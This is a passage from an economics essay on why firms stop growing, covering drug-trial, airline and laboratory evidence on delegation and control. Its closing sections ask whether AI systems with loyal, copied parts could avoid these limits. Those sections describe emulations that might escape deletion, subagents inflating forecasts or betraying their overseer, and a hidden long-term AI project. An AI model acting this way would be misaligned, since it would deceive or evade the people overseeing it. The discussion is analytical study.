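| Of those, reached Phase III within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies with ample cash were the most likely to continue developing their drugs and had the least success. In their Phase II trials, tumours shrank in 4 per cent of patients, compared with 12 per cent in mature companies' trials. A shortage of money seems to have imposed some of the discipline that the managers lacked. Having a large partner does not seem to have done so, since the many early-stage companies developing drugs in alliances with established ones were about as likely to continue as those working alone.

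Guedj and Scharfstein's result barely changed when they controlled for a drug's originality and the size of its market, either of which could give a small company good reason to take more risks. They found little difference in originality between the drugs of early-stage and mature companies. The few drugs that early-stage companies brought to market also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year, against $204 million for those of mature companies.

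But reluctance to stop cannot explain the whole gap. A company with a lower standard should advance every drug that a stricter one would, plus some worse ones. More of its trials would fail, but at least as many of the drugs it started with should win approval. Yet only 6 per cent of the early-stage companies' drugs won approval, against 15 per cent for mature companies. The small companies may have started with worse drugs, run their trials less well or lacked money for Phase III. In an earlier study, Patricia Danzon and colleagues credited large companies' success to experience. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 drug projects, adds that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so the drugs that enter trials are not a fair sample of what each kind of company discovers.

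Even with that qualification, the study is a reason not to treat independent firms as the ideal. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model a large funder keeps bad projects alive, whereas here small companies did so with money they already had. High-powered incentives can make a manager work hard on a project he should abandon. This does not conflict with Seru's findings, because a head office might be good at dropping weak projects and, for that reason, discourage people from proposing unusual ones.

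### How head offices divide money

The advantage of the large drug companies depends on senior managers choosing well among projects. Economists call the allocation of funds within a company an internal capital market, and many early studies found that it worked badly. According to Guedj and Scharfstein, much of this research concluded that conglomerates used money from fast-growing divisions to support slow-growing ones, a practice critics called "corporate socialism".

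Suppose a company has $100 million to invest. Its first division can earn 20 per cent a year on up to $80 million, and its second can earn 5 per cent on up to $50 million. The company earns $17 million a year if the head office gives the first division $80 million and the second the remaining $20 million, but only $12.5 million if it splits the money equally to avoid conflict between them.

Early studies also found that investors valued conglomerates less than matching collections of single-business firms. This looked like strong evidence against common ownership, because the discount seemed to measure all the value lost to problems after a merger.

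However, companies do not diversify at random. Suppose a group of companies trades 15 per cent below its peers because its industry is in decline, and these companies then buy others in search of growth. If the discount stays the same, a researcher who looks only at the period after the purchases will wrongly attribute it to diversification. Koh and colleagues cite several later studies in which the discount disappeared or became a premium once researchers accounted for this problem and for measurement errors. The average discount is therefore poor evidence that mergers destroy value, though it does not follow that head offices allocate money well.

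Other studies found companies moving money from less profitable industries to more profitable ones. The value of this depends on how well banks and investors already move money to where it is most productive. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates shifted resources between industries in response to shocks to the financial sector, partly making up for the failure of outside markets to do so. But a shared pool of money also spreads problems across a company. IESE's *How HQ crises disrupt global retail operations* (2025) describes research by Timo Sohl, Brian McCann and Govert Vroom in which foreign subsidiaries could suffer disproportionately from a crisis at headquarters. An independent retailer would have avoided that risk but would also have had no parent to help it.

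### Airlines in bad weather

Airlines show more clearly how an owner uses the power to override, because researchers can time the results. Major American airlines such as Delta and United hire regional carriers to fly short routes under their brands. The majors own some of these carriers, but most are independent. The major sets the schedule, sells the tickets and keeps the revenue. The regional receives a flat fee for each flight and some rewards for punctuality.

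In bad weather the Federal Aviation Administration reduces the number of landings at an airport. A major airline then wants to delay or cancel its less valuable flights so that more valuable ones can use their landing slots. It can do this at will with its own flights and those of a subsidiary. With an independent regional airline, it needs the regional to agree at short notice to a change that costs the regional money and mainly benefits the major.

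Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman studied this problem in papers published in 2009 and 2010. *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025) reports their finding that a major airline can make changes at a carrier it owns that an independent carrier would resist. The 2010 paper found that the major's own flights had shorter delays at airports where it relied less on outside carriers. In these cases, overriding the owned carrier brings a gain, as the second step of the puzzle assumes.

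Forbes, Gil and Zanarone studied whether ownership also improves how people work. A major's freedom to swap slots depends on who operates the other flights on a route, so they compared flights that the same major sold on the same route. This comparison holds the benefit of swapping slots roughly constant and leaves the effect of who manages the staff. Their data cover 627,822 flights that landed in the United States in the winter of 2017.

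On ordinary days, flights run by the major airline arrived about seven minutes earlier, relative to schedule, than similar flights run by independent regional airlines. The gap grew by three minutes on days when the authorities restricted landings. Forbes and colleagues think the major can supervise and reward its own crews and ground managers in ways it cannot when they work for another company. People in the industry told them that regional planes sometimes leave the gate later than the major would like.

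Regionals that the major owned were also more punctual than independent ones, but their advantage was much smaller than that of flights the major ran itself. An owned regional has its own staff and managers, so it is fairly close to a company that someone has bought and left to run as before.

The seven-minute figure may partly reflect differences in aircraft, because majors fly different aircraft from regionals. Forbes and colleagues controlled for the number of seats and the general type of aircraft, but they could not compare a major with a regional flying the same model. They could make that comparison between owned and independent regionals, and the owned ones were still more punctual in most of their calculations.

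Some independent carriers did as well as the majors. Forbes and colleagues expected this where a carrier's long-term relationship with a major was valuable enough to sustain informal promises. They identified such relationships by looking for regionals that a major had assigned to routes with especially bad weather, reasoning that it would give those routes only to partners it could rely on. On days without landing restrictions, these partners' flights were delayed about seven minutes less than those of other independents. This suggests that comparing owned suppliers with all outside suppliers exaggerates the effect of ownership. However, a major might give difficult routes to carriers that are simply better at flying in bad weather, and those carriers would be punctual regardless of the relationship's value.

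The study does not refute Williamson's claim that ownership weakens incentives. Pilots and ground managers do not own the planes in either case, so a merger does not take an owner's incentive away from them. Many truck drivers do own their vehicles, and the evidence from trucking is consistent with his claim. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2004 study by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, who found that shippers came to own more of the trucks once on-board computers let them monitor the drivers. As with the craftsman using somebody else's lathe, ownership by the shipper makes more sense when the shipper can check how the driver treats the truck.

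Airlines also care about more than punctuality. Major airlines use independent regionals mainly to avoid the higher wages they have negotiated with their own unions. If a major took over all its regional flights, they might arrive earlier, but the airline could still lose money.

### When headquarters intervenes often

The studies above compare different owners. *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), by Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen, Michael Glock and Nicolai Foss, examines what happens inside one company when headquarters overrules its units more or less often. It uses surveys from two periods at a large European financial company, covering 528 units in 13 countries. Each unit belonged to one of 48 functions, such as information technology or human resources.

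One study measured the "intervention frequency climate", the shared impression among a function's units of how often headquarters intervenes in their decisions. Units carried out their function's strategy significantly better when they thought headquarters intervened often. This result held after controlling for differences in structure and staff.

Foss explains in *More on Selective Intervention* why this might happen. A manager who is rarely overruled may take an intervention as a sign of distrust. If headquarters intervenes everywhere and often, employees may come to see this as ordinary guidance and as proof that headquarters is serious about its plans. He adds that selective intervention could cause confusion because nobody knows when the next intervention will come. Employees at Oticon had complained of something similar. Foss also doubts that headquarters would have survived so long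 if they were as harmful as his earlier work implied.

The survey is a fair challenge to the idea that a good owner should nearly always stay out, but Williamson's argument does not depend on that idea. An owner who overruled a unit every day would still be intervening selectively if each decision brought a net gain. The survey measured how often people thought headquarters intervened, not whether the interventions were worthwhile or whether staff could predict them.

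The outcome being measured also matters. Intervention is largely meant to get headquarters' strategy carried out, and a unit could do that very well without any new ideas. The inventors Seru studied needed to pursue ideas that their superiors could not easily judge. Frequent intervention could help a human resources office adopt a new procedure and still discourage a laboratory from trying an unusual experiment.

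All 528 units also belonged to the same company, so there were no independent suppliers for comparison. Williamson had already expected that weak incentives would make employees easier to coordinate. If the managers had little personal stake in their units' results, headquarters could overrule them without destroying much of an incentive. The finding is therefore compatible with his account of why firms exist, but it provides little evidence about why they stop growing.

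There are also statistical reasons for caution. Climate is a property of a function, not of a single unit, so the main comparison is among 48 functions, all in one company. Surveying people twice helps to establish which came first, but an energetic function head might both intervene more and draw up a better strategy. To rule out that explanation, the company would have to change how often it intervened without changing who was in charge.

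### One effect with several possible causes

The 60 per cent fall that Seru found is among the most direct estimates of the effect of ownership in this literature, but it does not show the cause. Inventors may have expected smaller rewards or feared that headquarters would take their budgets. A merger also changes things that have little to do with incentives.

Reorganisation usually follows a merger. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm*, found that within three years buyers sold 27 per cent of the plants they acquired and closed another 19 per cent. These buyers were not leaving the businesses to run as before, so the average effect of such mergers is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. Koh and colleagues suspect that layoffs, relocation and worry about jobs explain why acquired inventors produce less. If so, the inventors'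 output should recover once the upheaval is over. Output should also fall somewhat after mergers between similar businesses, which often reorganise too, but Seru found no such fall.

Inventors may also start working on different problems. Bena, Erel and colleagues, in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the wording of patents and found that patents by acquired companies' inventors became 29 to 47 per cent more specific to the buyer's own inventions after a merger. Work tailored to one company may be valuable to it but of little use to others, who would then cite it less often. Seru's measure would record this as a loss of originality even if the inventors were working as hard as ever. The apparent loss would result from asset specificity, which is the usual reason for a merger.

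Seru found that the fall was larger where buyers moved money between divisions more actively. This favours the explanation based on fear of losing budgets but is not decisive, since such buyers may also have reorganised more or paid inventors differently. Forbes and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion because they could hold one effect of ownership steady across airlines while another varied. Researchers cannot separate the effects this way with patent records, which also do not show what inventors expected to earn or whether they believed their new owner's promises.

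## Laboratory experiments on authority and interference

Laboratory experiments let researchers set the payoff for each outcome, ask participants what they expect and change one rule at a time, which they cannot do with company records. Economists have used these experiments to study whether people with authority can refrain from interfering with others, and how interference affects effort.

### A game with 36 cards

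Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole into a game between a principal, who starts with the right to choose a project, and an agent. The projects are 36 cards on a computer screen. One card is face up and pays both players a small amount. The other 35 are face down and consist of a red card, which is best for the principal, a blue card, which is best for the agent, and 33 blanks. Choosing a card at random pays so badly that someone has to find out which card is which.

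Fehr and colleagues ran four versions with different payoffs. In this one, the principal has the most to gain by giving up control:

| Card | Principal's points | Agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Blue | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Face-up card | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round goes as follows:

1. The principal keeps the right to choose or gives it to the agent. She cannot take it back during the round.
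2. Each player privately buys a chance of seeing all the cards. A chance of e costs 25e² points, so a 20 per cent chance costs 1 point and certainty costs 25.
3. The player without the right to choose recommends a card.
4. The player with the right to choose picks one.

If both players care only about their own points, a principal who keeps control should buy a 45 per cent chance of seeing the cards, and the agent should buy a 35 per cent chance. She finds the red card herself in 45 per cent of rounds. In another 19 per cent, only the agent sees the cards, so she follows his advice and takes the blue card. After paying for her search, she averages 23.3 points.

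If the principal hands over control, the agent raises his chance of finding a good card to 55 per cent, and she can cut hers to 25 per cent. She gets 5 points less whenever he picks blue over red, but he finds a good card more often and she spends less on searching. Her average rises to 25.6 points, and the agent's rises from 17.2 to 20.1.

### Principals who would not let go

The players, mostly students in Zurich, kept the same role for ten rounds and met a new partner in each. In two versions the blue card paid the principal only 20 points, so she did better by keeping control, and principals delegated in 14 and 16 per cent of rounds. In the other two versions the blue card paid her 35 points and she should always have delegated, but principals did so in only 36 and 43 per cent of rounds. In the version shown above, 40 per cent of principals never delegated.

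In that version, principals earned less when they kept control, averaging 18.4 points against 26.6 when they delegated. Agents also earned less, with 15.9 points against 18.1. Principals chose whether to delegate, so some of the gap may reflect differences between those who did and those who did not. But Fehr and colleagues had also asked each principal how hard she expected the agent to search. By those estimates, delegating would have earned the principal more in 92 per cent of the cases where she kept control, and in 75 per cent even if she had then made no effort herself.

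Practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated in 56.5 per cent of the last 25 rounds.

This is some of the best evidence for what Williamson called the propensity to manage, though it points to a cause other than overconfidence. These principals kept control even though they had a reasonable idea of what their agents would do.

Fehr and colleagues think that many principals disliked being overruled. A principal who has delegated may see all the cards and recommend the red one, but the agent may still choose the blue one. The blue card earns her 35 points whether or not she has seen the cards. Yet principals were less likely to delegate again after being overruled than after the agent had chosen the blue card without their seeing the cards.

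Two more 25-round games support this explanation. In one, a player who gave up control could neither search nor make a recommendation, so nobody could overrule her. Principals delegated in 67 per cent of rounds in that game and 41 per cent in the ordinary one, even though delegation paid better in the ordinary one. The feeling behind this may be regret, since a principal who sees the red card after delegating knows she could have had it. Principals who turned down more small gambles in a separate task also delegated less, which fits regret, but people turn down gambles for other reasons too.

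### Effort under somebody else's authority

Even if nobody minds being overruled, a subordinate has less reason to search than he would if he were in charge, because what he finds matters only if the principal has found nothing. In the version shown above, seeing the cards is worth 30 extra points to him in that case. If the principal has a 45 per cent chance of seeing them herself, his information is worth 55 per cent of 30, or 16.5 points, on average. It would be worth 27.5 points if he were in charge. This is a simple form of incentive dilution, and it results from the principal's power to override him.

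The next table compares the model's predictions with the agents' actual efforts. Effort is the percentage chance of seeing the cards that they bought.

| Principal's points from blue | Agent's points from red | Agent in control, predicted | Actual | Agent as subordinate, predicted | Actual | Subordinate agents choosing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 45 | 68.1 | 25 | 22.8 | 39% |
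| 20 | 20 | 55 | 68.3 | 25 | 14.3 | 49% |
| 35 | 35 | 45 | 58.7 | 35 | 26.5 | 29% |
| 35 | 20 | 55 | 65.1 | 35 | 17.3 | 50% |

In the last row, the model predicts that losing control will reduce an agent's effort by 20 points, but the actual difference was 48. Subordinates' expectations can largely explain the rest without low morale. On average, they expected the principal to buy a 69 per cent chance of seeing the cards, not the predicted 45. Given these expectations, their most profitable effort averaged 18.4, close to what they chose. Principals did exert more effort than predicted, buying a 58 per cent chance. A principal who exerts too much effort can therefore discourage self-interested subordinates from exerting their own.

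The average obscures how many subordinate agents gave up. Half of their choices in this version were zero, while some other agents searched harder than was worthwhile. Choosing zero is hard to justify financially, because a 5 per cent chance of seeing the cards costs 0.06 points and brings in about 0.46, even with a principal who is 69 per cent likely to see them herself.

These agents do not seem to have been punishing principals for refusing to delegate. Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference in the agents' efforts in another treatment, where a computer's virtual coin toss decided who had control instead of the principal. They suggest regret as an explanation here too, because a subordinate who never sees the cards cannot have his discovery overruled.

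### The price of deciding for oneself

Principals kept control in a third of rounds even when nobody could overrule them afterwards. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. That value is hard to isolate because people may also keep control when they expect a better or safer result.

The experiment had two parts. In the first, a principal stated the lowest effort by an agent at which she would let him decide. At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between deciding herself and delegating. Each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and a known chance of success. In the second part, she put a cash value on the same two lotteries, now presented as plain gambles with no decision right attached. If the right to decide was worth nothing to her, the two values should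 be equal.

Suppose a participant faces a lottery worth 20 francs to her when she decides for herself, and will delegate only in return for a lottery worth at least 23. She is giving up 3 francs, or 15 per cent, to keep control. Bartling and colleagues found an average premium of about 17 per cent, which rose when more money was at stake. If owners felt the same way about their divisions, they would turn down many arrangements that would make them slightly richer.

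The 17 per cent premium could reflect a wish to rely on one's own judgement, to be free of interference or to have power over somebody else's pay. The experiment did not separate these motives. Only the last is a wish to control other people, so the premium probably overstates how much people value controlling others.

### Imposing a minimum

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied control from the subordinate's side in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum or leave him free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so imposing the minimum should always make the principal better off.

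| Minimum available | Principals who imposed it | Average given under the minimum | Average given when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 29% | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 48% | 25.4 | 26.7 |

When principals could impose a minimum of 10, those who trusted their agents instead received an average of 46 points, while those who imposed the minimum received 35. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

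Later results were less striking. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a replication attempt with the same main title, used a minimum of 10. They found some hidden costs again, but these did not outweigh the benefits, and most principals imposed the minimum. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, first published in 2012, reported four more repetitions and largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, though they were usually too small to make control counterproductive. The hidden costs did outweigh the benefits in an extra experiment that paid everyone a flat fee whatever they chose, which may be because people express more resentment when they lose no money by doing so.

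The original result and the repetitions conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that, without control, four agents in ten would give nothing and the other six would give 30 points each, for an average of 18. A minimum of 10 makes the four selfish agents give 10. If the other six resent the minimum enough to cut their gifts to 20, the average falls to 16. If they cut their gifts only to 25, the average rises to 19. Control has a hidden cost in both cases, because the six give less, but it reduces the total only in the first. The minimum would also look better in a sample with more selfish people.

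Imposing a minimum is also a mild form of interference, because the principal announces it before the agent acts and does not overturn anything the agent has done. Falk and Kosfeld's results are therefore better evidence of how people react to distrust than of whether an owner can restrain himself later.

### Strangers playing for an hour

A session of the card game's main versions lasted about an hour and paid an average of 33.5 Swiss francs, or $35. A principal who clung to control lost little money. A company that gave up a similar share of its earnings every year might go bankrupt or replace its chief executive, but principals in the games faced no such pressure. Players also met a new partner in each round, so principals could not build the kind of reputation with any one agent that relational contracts depend on.

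Real owners could also be more reluctant to delegate than the students, who received their authority by chance. Fehr and colleagues suspect that earning authority through good performance might increase this reluctance. Managers may think they know better than their subordinates, or may lose status by delegating. However, real subordinates who dislike taking orders can look for jobs where they get fewer. The experiments establish that these motives exist, but we cannot infer from their percentages how often head offices interfere or how much it costs them.

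### A taste for control and a promise not worth keeping

People's reluctance to delegate, the premium they place on deciding and their resentment of a minimum all depend on likes and dislikes that a machine may not have. Without these, principals in the card game would delegate whenever it earned them more. Subordinates would still search less than people in control, because part of that gap comes only from the chance that someone will override them.

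The card game also makes delegation unusually easy, because the computer prevents the principal from taking back the right to choose once she hands it over. An owner who leaves a division to run itself can normally still overrule it. The principal would be in the same position if she kept the right to choose but promised to follow the agent's recommendation. If he believed her, he would search as hard as if he were in charge, and she would average 25.6 points. But if she then saw both coloured cards, she would get 35 points by following his advice and 40 by breaking her promise.

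A principal who cares only about her own points will break the promise. An agent who expects this will search as little as he would under her open control, and her average falls back to 23.3. This happens even if she neither enjoys power nor dislikes being overruled. In the experiment, principals who had kept control and seen the cards chose their own favourite every time, although in this version that choice reduced the two players' combined payoff from 75 points to 60. These principals had not promised to choose differently, and some people keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, so the experiment does not show how many would have kept such a promise.

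If the principal wanted to maximise the combined payoff, she would choose the blue card willingly, so the promise would be easy to keep. Some commitment problems would remain. In Crémer's model, even a well-meaning owner weakens effort by forgiving failure.

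## Does an AI whose parts share one goal avoid the costs of a large firm?

Forgiveness weakens effort in Crémer's model because the manager works mainly to keep his job. Suppose instead that he cares about the project as much as the owner does, and that success is worth 20 to each of them. Hard work still costs him 2 and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. That increase is now worth 6 to him, so he works hard whether or not the owner would forgive a failure.

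A benevolent overseer is therefore not enough to avoid the costs of a large firm if the parts need to be motivated. But if every part shares the overseer's goal, no threats or rewards are needed. Several writers on AI expect that a single system could have such parts, and so could grow far past the size at which firms stop growing.

### Hanson's divisions

In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson poses Williamson's puzzle in almost the same form by comparing two arrangements. In the first, a dozen public companies each have their own chief executive, board and investors. They publish accounts and pay the chief executive according to results. In the second, the same dozen units are divisions of one company. Each division keeps the same accounts and gives its manager the same incentives, and investors can buy "tracking stocks", which let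 them bet on one division. The company's chief executive usually leaves the divisions alone but "looks for rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities", which is what Williamson calls selective intervention.

Hanson sorted the possible explanations into "can't" and "won't". Either a division cannot reproduce an independent firm's accounts, investors or incentives, or it can but few chief executives will let it. Hanson found the second more plausible. A chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and should perhaps earn less than the people who run them, which conflicts with his higher status. When nobody is sure how much management a firm needs, he can make a case for higher pay by intervening more than he should. A reader proposed Milgrom and Roberts's influence costs as a "can't" explanation, but Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that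 their paper did not add much.

If Hanson is right, an AI could easily avoid the problem, because its overseer need not care about salary or standing. The economist Arnold Kling suggested to him that chief executives also overrate their own decisions, and an AI could make that mistake without being vain. Williamson's account of broken promises is a "can't" explanation, since it applies to an owner who would gladly leave the divisions alone but cannot make anyone believe it. Hanson's question, put more generally in Econlib (2009), is whether a designated final decision maker can defer to an order that nobody designed.

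### The case for a single AI

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, gave the fullest argument that AI would remove the limit on the size of firms. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) considers a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can do the full range of human mental work. The workers could be copies of one system, and each would try to do what the chief executive wants. Large companies already save money by spreading fixed costs, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes almost all of that cost to differences in values, including the cost of monitoring, auditing, costly displays of trustworthiness, and trades that fail because one side knows something the other does not.

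Dai's main example is a monopolist who cannot find out what each customer would pay. Suppose a company makes a part for $50 and has two possible customers, one who would pay up to $100 and one who would pay up to $70. It would earn a $50 profit by selling one part at $100, but only $40 by selling two at $70. So it charges $100, and a trade that would have created $20 of value never happens. Asking the customers doesn't help, since both have reason to name a low figure.

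Dai argues that copies with the same values "can just ask each other to honestly tell them" what they know. If all three units belonged to one such system, the supplier would charge $50, the cost of making one more part, and both customers would buy. Neither side would care how much of the gain appeared in its own accounts. Dai concluded that, considering efficiency alone, copies of one AGI might as well control the whole economy, and expected some countries to realize this and try it.

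A reader of Dai's post noticed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made many of the same points in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that agency problems and bureaucracy hold back human organisations as they grow, but that an AI's modules "need not have individual preferences that diverge from those of the system". He claimed only that an AI could avoid a sizeable part of these inefficiencies. He also warned that a project with perfectly loyal parts could pursue secret plans for a long time, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. Bostrom had been more guarded about the effects of size in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, and he thought that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden for some kinds, depending on their structure and technology.

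Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had described how a group might get loyal parts and keep them loyal. Whole brain emulations are programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. Carl Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The method works as follows:

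1. The group picks an emulation that seems loyal and tests copies of it in staged situations, while also examining the software directly.
2. It saves the emulation in that state and makes as many copies as it needs.
3. After a short period of work it deletes each copy and starts a fresh one from the saved state, before the copy's values have had time to change.

Emulations that share one goal could cooperate without courts or contracts. They would also be more productive, because the group could save a worker at its most alert and run copies only from that state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The gain depends on each copy being willing to be deleted, and an emulation that cared about its own survival would prefer to escape.

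In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies similar ideas to future language models. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy would keep sending out specialised versions of itself and reabsorbing what they learned. Every employee would work only for the company's profit. Patel puts the chance that this roughly describes future firms at 25 per cent. He doubts that one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because internal planning needs an outside test such as profit and loss. He also expects the conflict of interest to shift from inside the firm to between its shareholders, who would know almost nothing, and the AI running it, which would know everything.

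Patel's firm would do very little selective intervention, because its central mind would have enough attention to review every code change and answer every customer. Patel calls this micromanagement and considers it an advantage. An overseer like that leaves its units alone only if they know something it doesn't or can act sooner.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh reach a similar view from economics. They write that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth "seem *intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". Most people dislike work, for instance, but a developer can in principle design an AI's rewards so that it has no wish to shirk and needs no monitoring. They also cite a 2023 model in which the cost of keeping different skills in one organisation falls gradually, until the economy switches abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across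 many industries.

### Which costs need a conflict of goals

The costs of a large firm have different causes, so an AI might avoid some and not others. These writers mostly treat the costs together, but the next table lists them separately. The third column is for the case where every part shares the overseer's goal, and the last is for the case where goals differ but the overseer can copy and inspect its parts.

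| Cost | What it depends on | With a shared goal | With copying and inspection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected machines | Different goals, hidden wear | Gone | Small if the wear shows up in records |
| Manipulated accounts | Different goals, an owner who keeps the books | Gone | Remains |
| Disputed credit | Different goals, contributions that are hard to separate | No quarrel, but the overseer still has to find out what worked | Smaller |
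| Forgiveness and rescue | Parts that need a threat, an owner who cannot commit to it | Gone | Could shrink or grow |
| Favour-trading | Different goals, deals the owner cannot see | Gone | Smaller, unless parts can hide their deals |
| Influence activities | Different goals, private information, an owner who cannot refuse to listen | Mostly gone | Smaller if the overseer can check claims |
| Broken promises | Different goals, an owner who cannot commit | Gone | Remains |
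| Overconfident meddling | A mistaken belief | Remains | Smaller if the overseer tests its judgement against results |

Every row but the last involves a part that wants something the overseer does not. The supply manager in Williamson's story runs the machines too hard because somebody else will pay for the damage. A subagent with the overseer's goal would count that damage as its own loss. It would also work just as hard if the overseer cut its transfer price, because it was not working to increase its account balance. The overseer therefore doesn't need to make such a subagent any promises that it might later break.

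Inspection lets the overseer check the parts, but it is a weaker remedy because it does little to protect the parts from the overseer. If a subagent works for a reward that the overseer calculates, the overseer's ability to read the subagent's mind won't make the subagent trust the calculation. The subagent would have to inspect the overseer. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find, and they cite a 2004 result in which this lets two self-interested players cooperate even if they meet only once. A subagent might therefore read the overseer's code and see that it will give the promised reward. But a unified superintelligence could rewrite that code once the work was done.

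Better inspection could even make an overseer more likely to forgive failures, if it reveals a subagent's ability but not its effort. An overseer that learned only how able its subagents were would be tempted to keep a capable one after a failure, as Crémer's owner is. If it could see exactly how hard the subagent had tried, it would have no need to excuse avoidable failures.

Copying only partly resolves disputes over credit. In Williamson's example, one division suggests a new process, another develops it, and together they save $160,000. An AI could rerun the work without each division in turn to measure what it added. Removing either one would reduce the saving to zero, so each added $160,000. Those contributions total $320,000, twice what the firm has to share. The reruns measure both contributions correctly but don't determine how to divide the money, which subagents with one goal wouldn't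 need to do.

Influence activities can persist under a shared goal if the parts disagree about facts. Suppose a subagent expects its project to produce 100, but the overseer has found that such forecasts run too high and cuts each one by a fifth. If the subagent believes its own forecast is an exception, it has reason to report 125 so that the overseer will arrive at 100. It does this for the good of the whole system. Other subagents may do the same, and the overseer then has to discount their figures further. Subagents should be able to avoid most of this if they can pass on their evidence as well as a number.

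An overconfident overseer will override subagents that were right, even when they share its goal. If the subagents are copies of the overseer, they may share its error and fail to object. Hadfield and Koh expect copied agents' mistakes to be more closely correlated than different people's mistakes, which makes the copies' mistakes less likely to cancel out.

### Whether the parts would share a goal

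The case for a single AI thus rests largely on the claim that its parts want the same thing. Making the parts identical does not guarantee this, because two copies of a selfish person would each want money for themselves. Shulman noticed this problem and suggested a partial answer. Suppose an emulation that cares only about its own future selves is about to make two copies. It cares equally about both, so it would want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself. It therefore has reason to change the values they will have, which would work if it knew how and did so before making them.

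Specialisation makes a shared goal harder to keep. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Dai that the argument in his post does not seem to hold for a system of AI services, each trained for a particular task. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had proposed such systems as a likely form for advanced AI. Services trained separately may have conflicting aims, much as a firm's departments do. Dai agreed, but saw this as a reason to expect a single AGI to outcompete such systems.

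Hanson raised a related objection to Shulman's proposal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias. As he reads it, Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can easily store. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate values from the rest of a large mind that cleanly. When parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. He adds that evolution and culture have long been shaping human minds for loyal teams, so making them more loyal still would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

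Replacing each copy with a fresh one stops the drift but throws away what the copy has learned. Shulman's remedy is to save a new state once a copy has learned the job and make further copies from that. The new state would also include any change in values that came with the skill, so the group would have to test for loyalty again. Copies with different skills may also be impossible to merge. A group that used a single version for every task would have to accept one that was good on average but worse at each job than a specialist. Dai thinks emulations face this trade-off more than AGIs would, because copies of an AGI could specialise and "probably" keep the values of the whole.

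Some evidence suggests that copies of an AI would not automatically keep the same goal if they were trained for different tasks. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then also gave alarming advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring an assassin to solve trouble with a spouse. Writing insecure code is a harmful task, though, and training a copy in accountancy might change its values much less.

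Hadfield and Koh compare a developer who rewards an AI for certain results to an employer writing a contract, since neither can provide for every case. Even if AI systems are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They add that developers usually train agents for narrow goals, such as serving more customers. Two agents with such goals may need contracts, records of past conduct or some form of money to cooperate, just as people do.

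A small difference in goals would matter more for some kinds of harm than for others. In the earlier example, a manager's effort e saves e and costs him e²/2, and he expects to keep half of the saving. Suppose he values each dollar that goes to the owner at w dollars of his own, where w runs from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (a fully shared goal). He then chooses an effort of (1 + w)/2, and the merger destroys (1 − w)²/8 in value.

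| Value he puts on the owner's dollar (w) | Effort | Value lost | Share of an independent supplier's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

In this example an imperfectly shared goal is nearly as good as a perfect one, but the manager can only work a little less. Suppose instead that a subagent with w at 0.9 can seize something it values at 100 by doing 105 worth of damage to the overseer. It counts that damage as only 94.5, so it goes ahead. If the overseer puts no value on what the subagent gained, the system loses the full 105. A near match in goals should therefore prevent slacking, but it may not prevent a few large betrayals.

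An overseer that sets up an internal market could also create the conflict itself. Competition motivates firms because each keeps its own profits. If the overseer trains subagents to maximise their own profits, they may come to pursue those profits at the expense of the whole, which would bring back the costs in the table. If it keeps them loyal, it avoids those costs but no longer needs high-powered incentives.

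### Plans too complicated to explain

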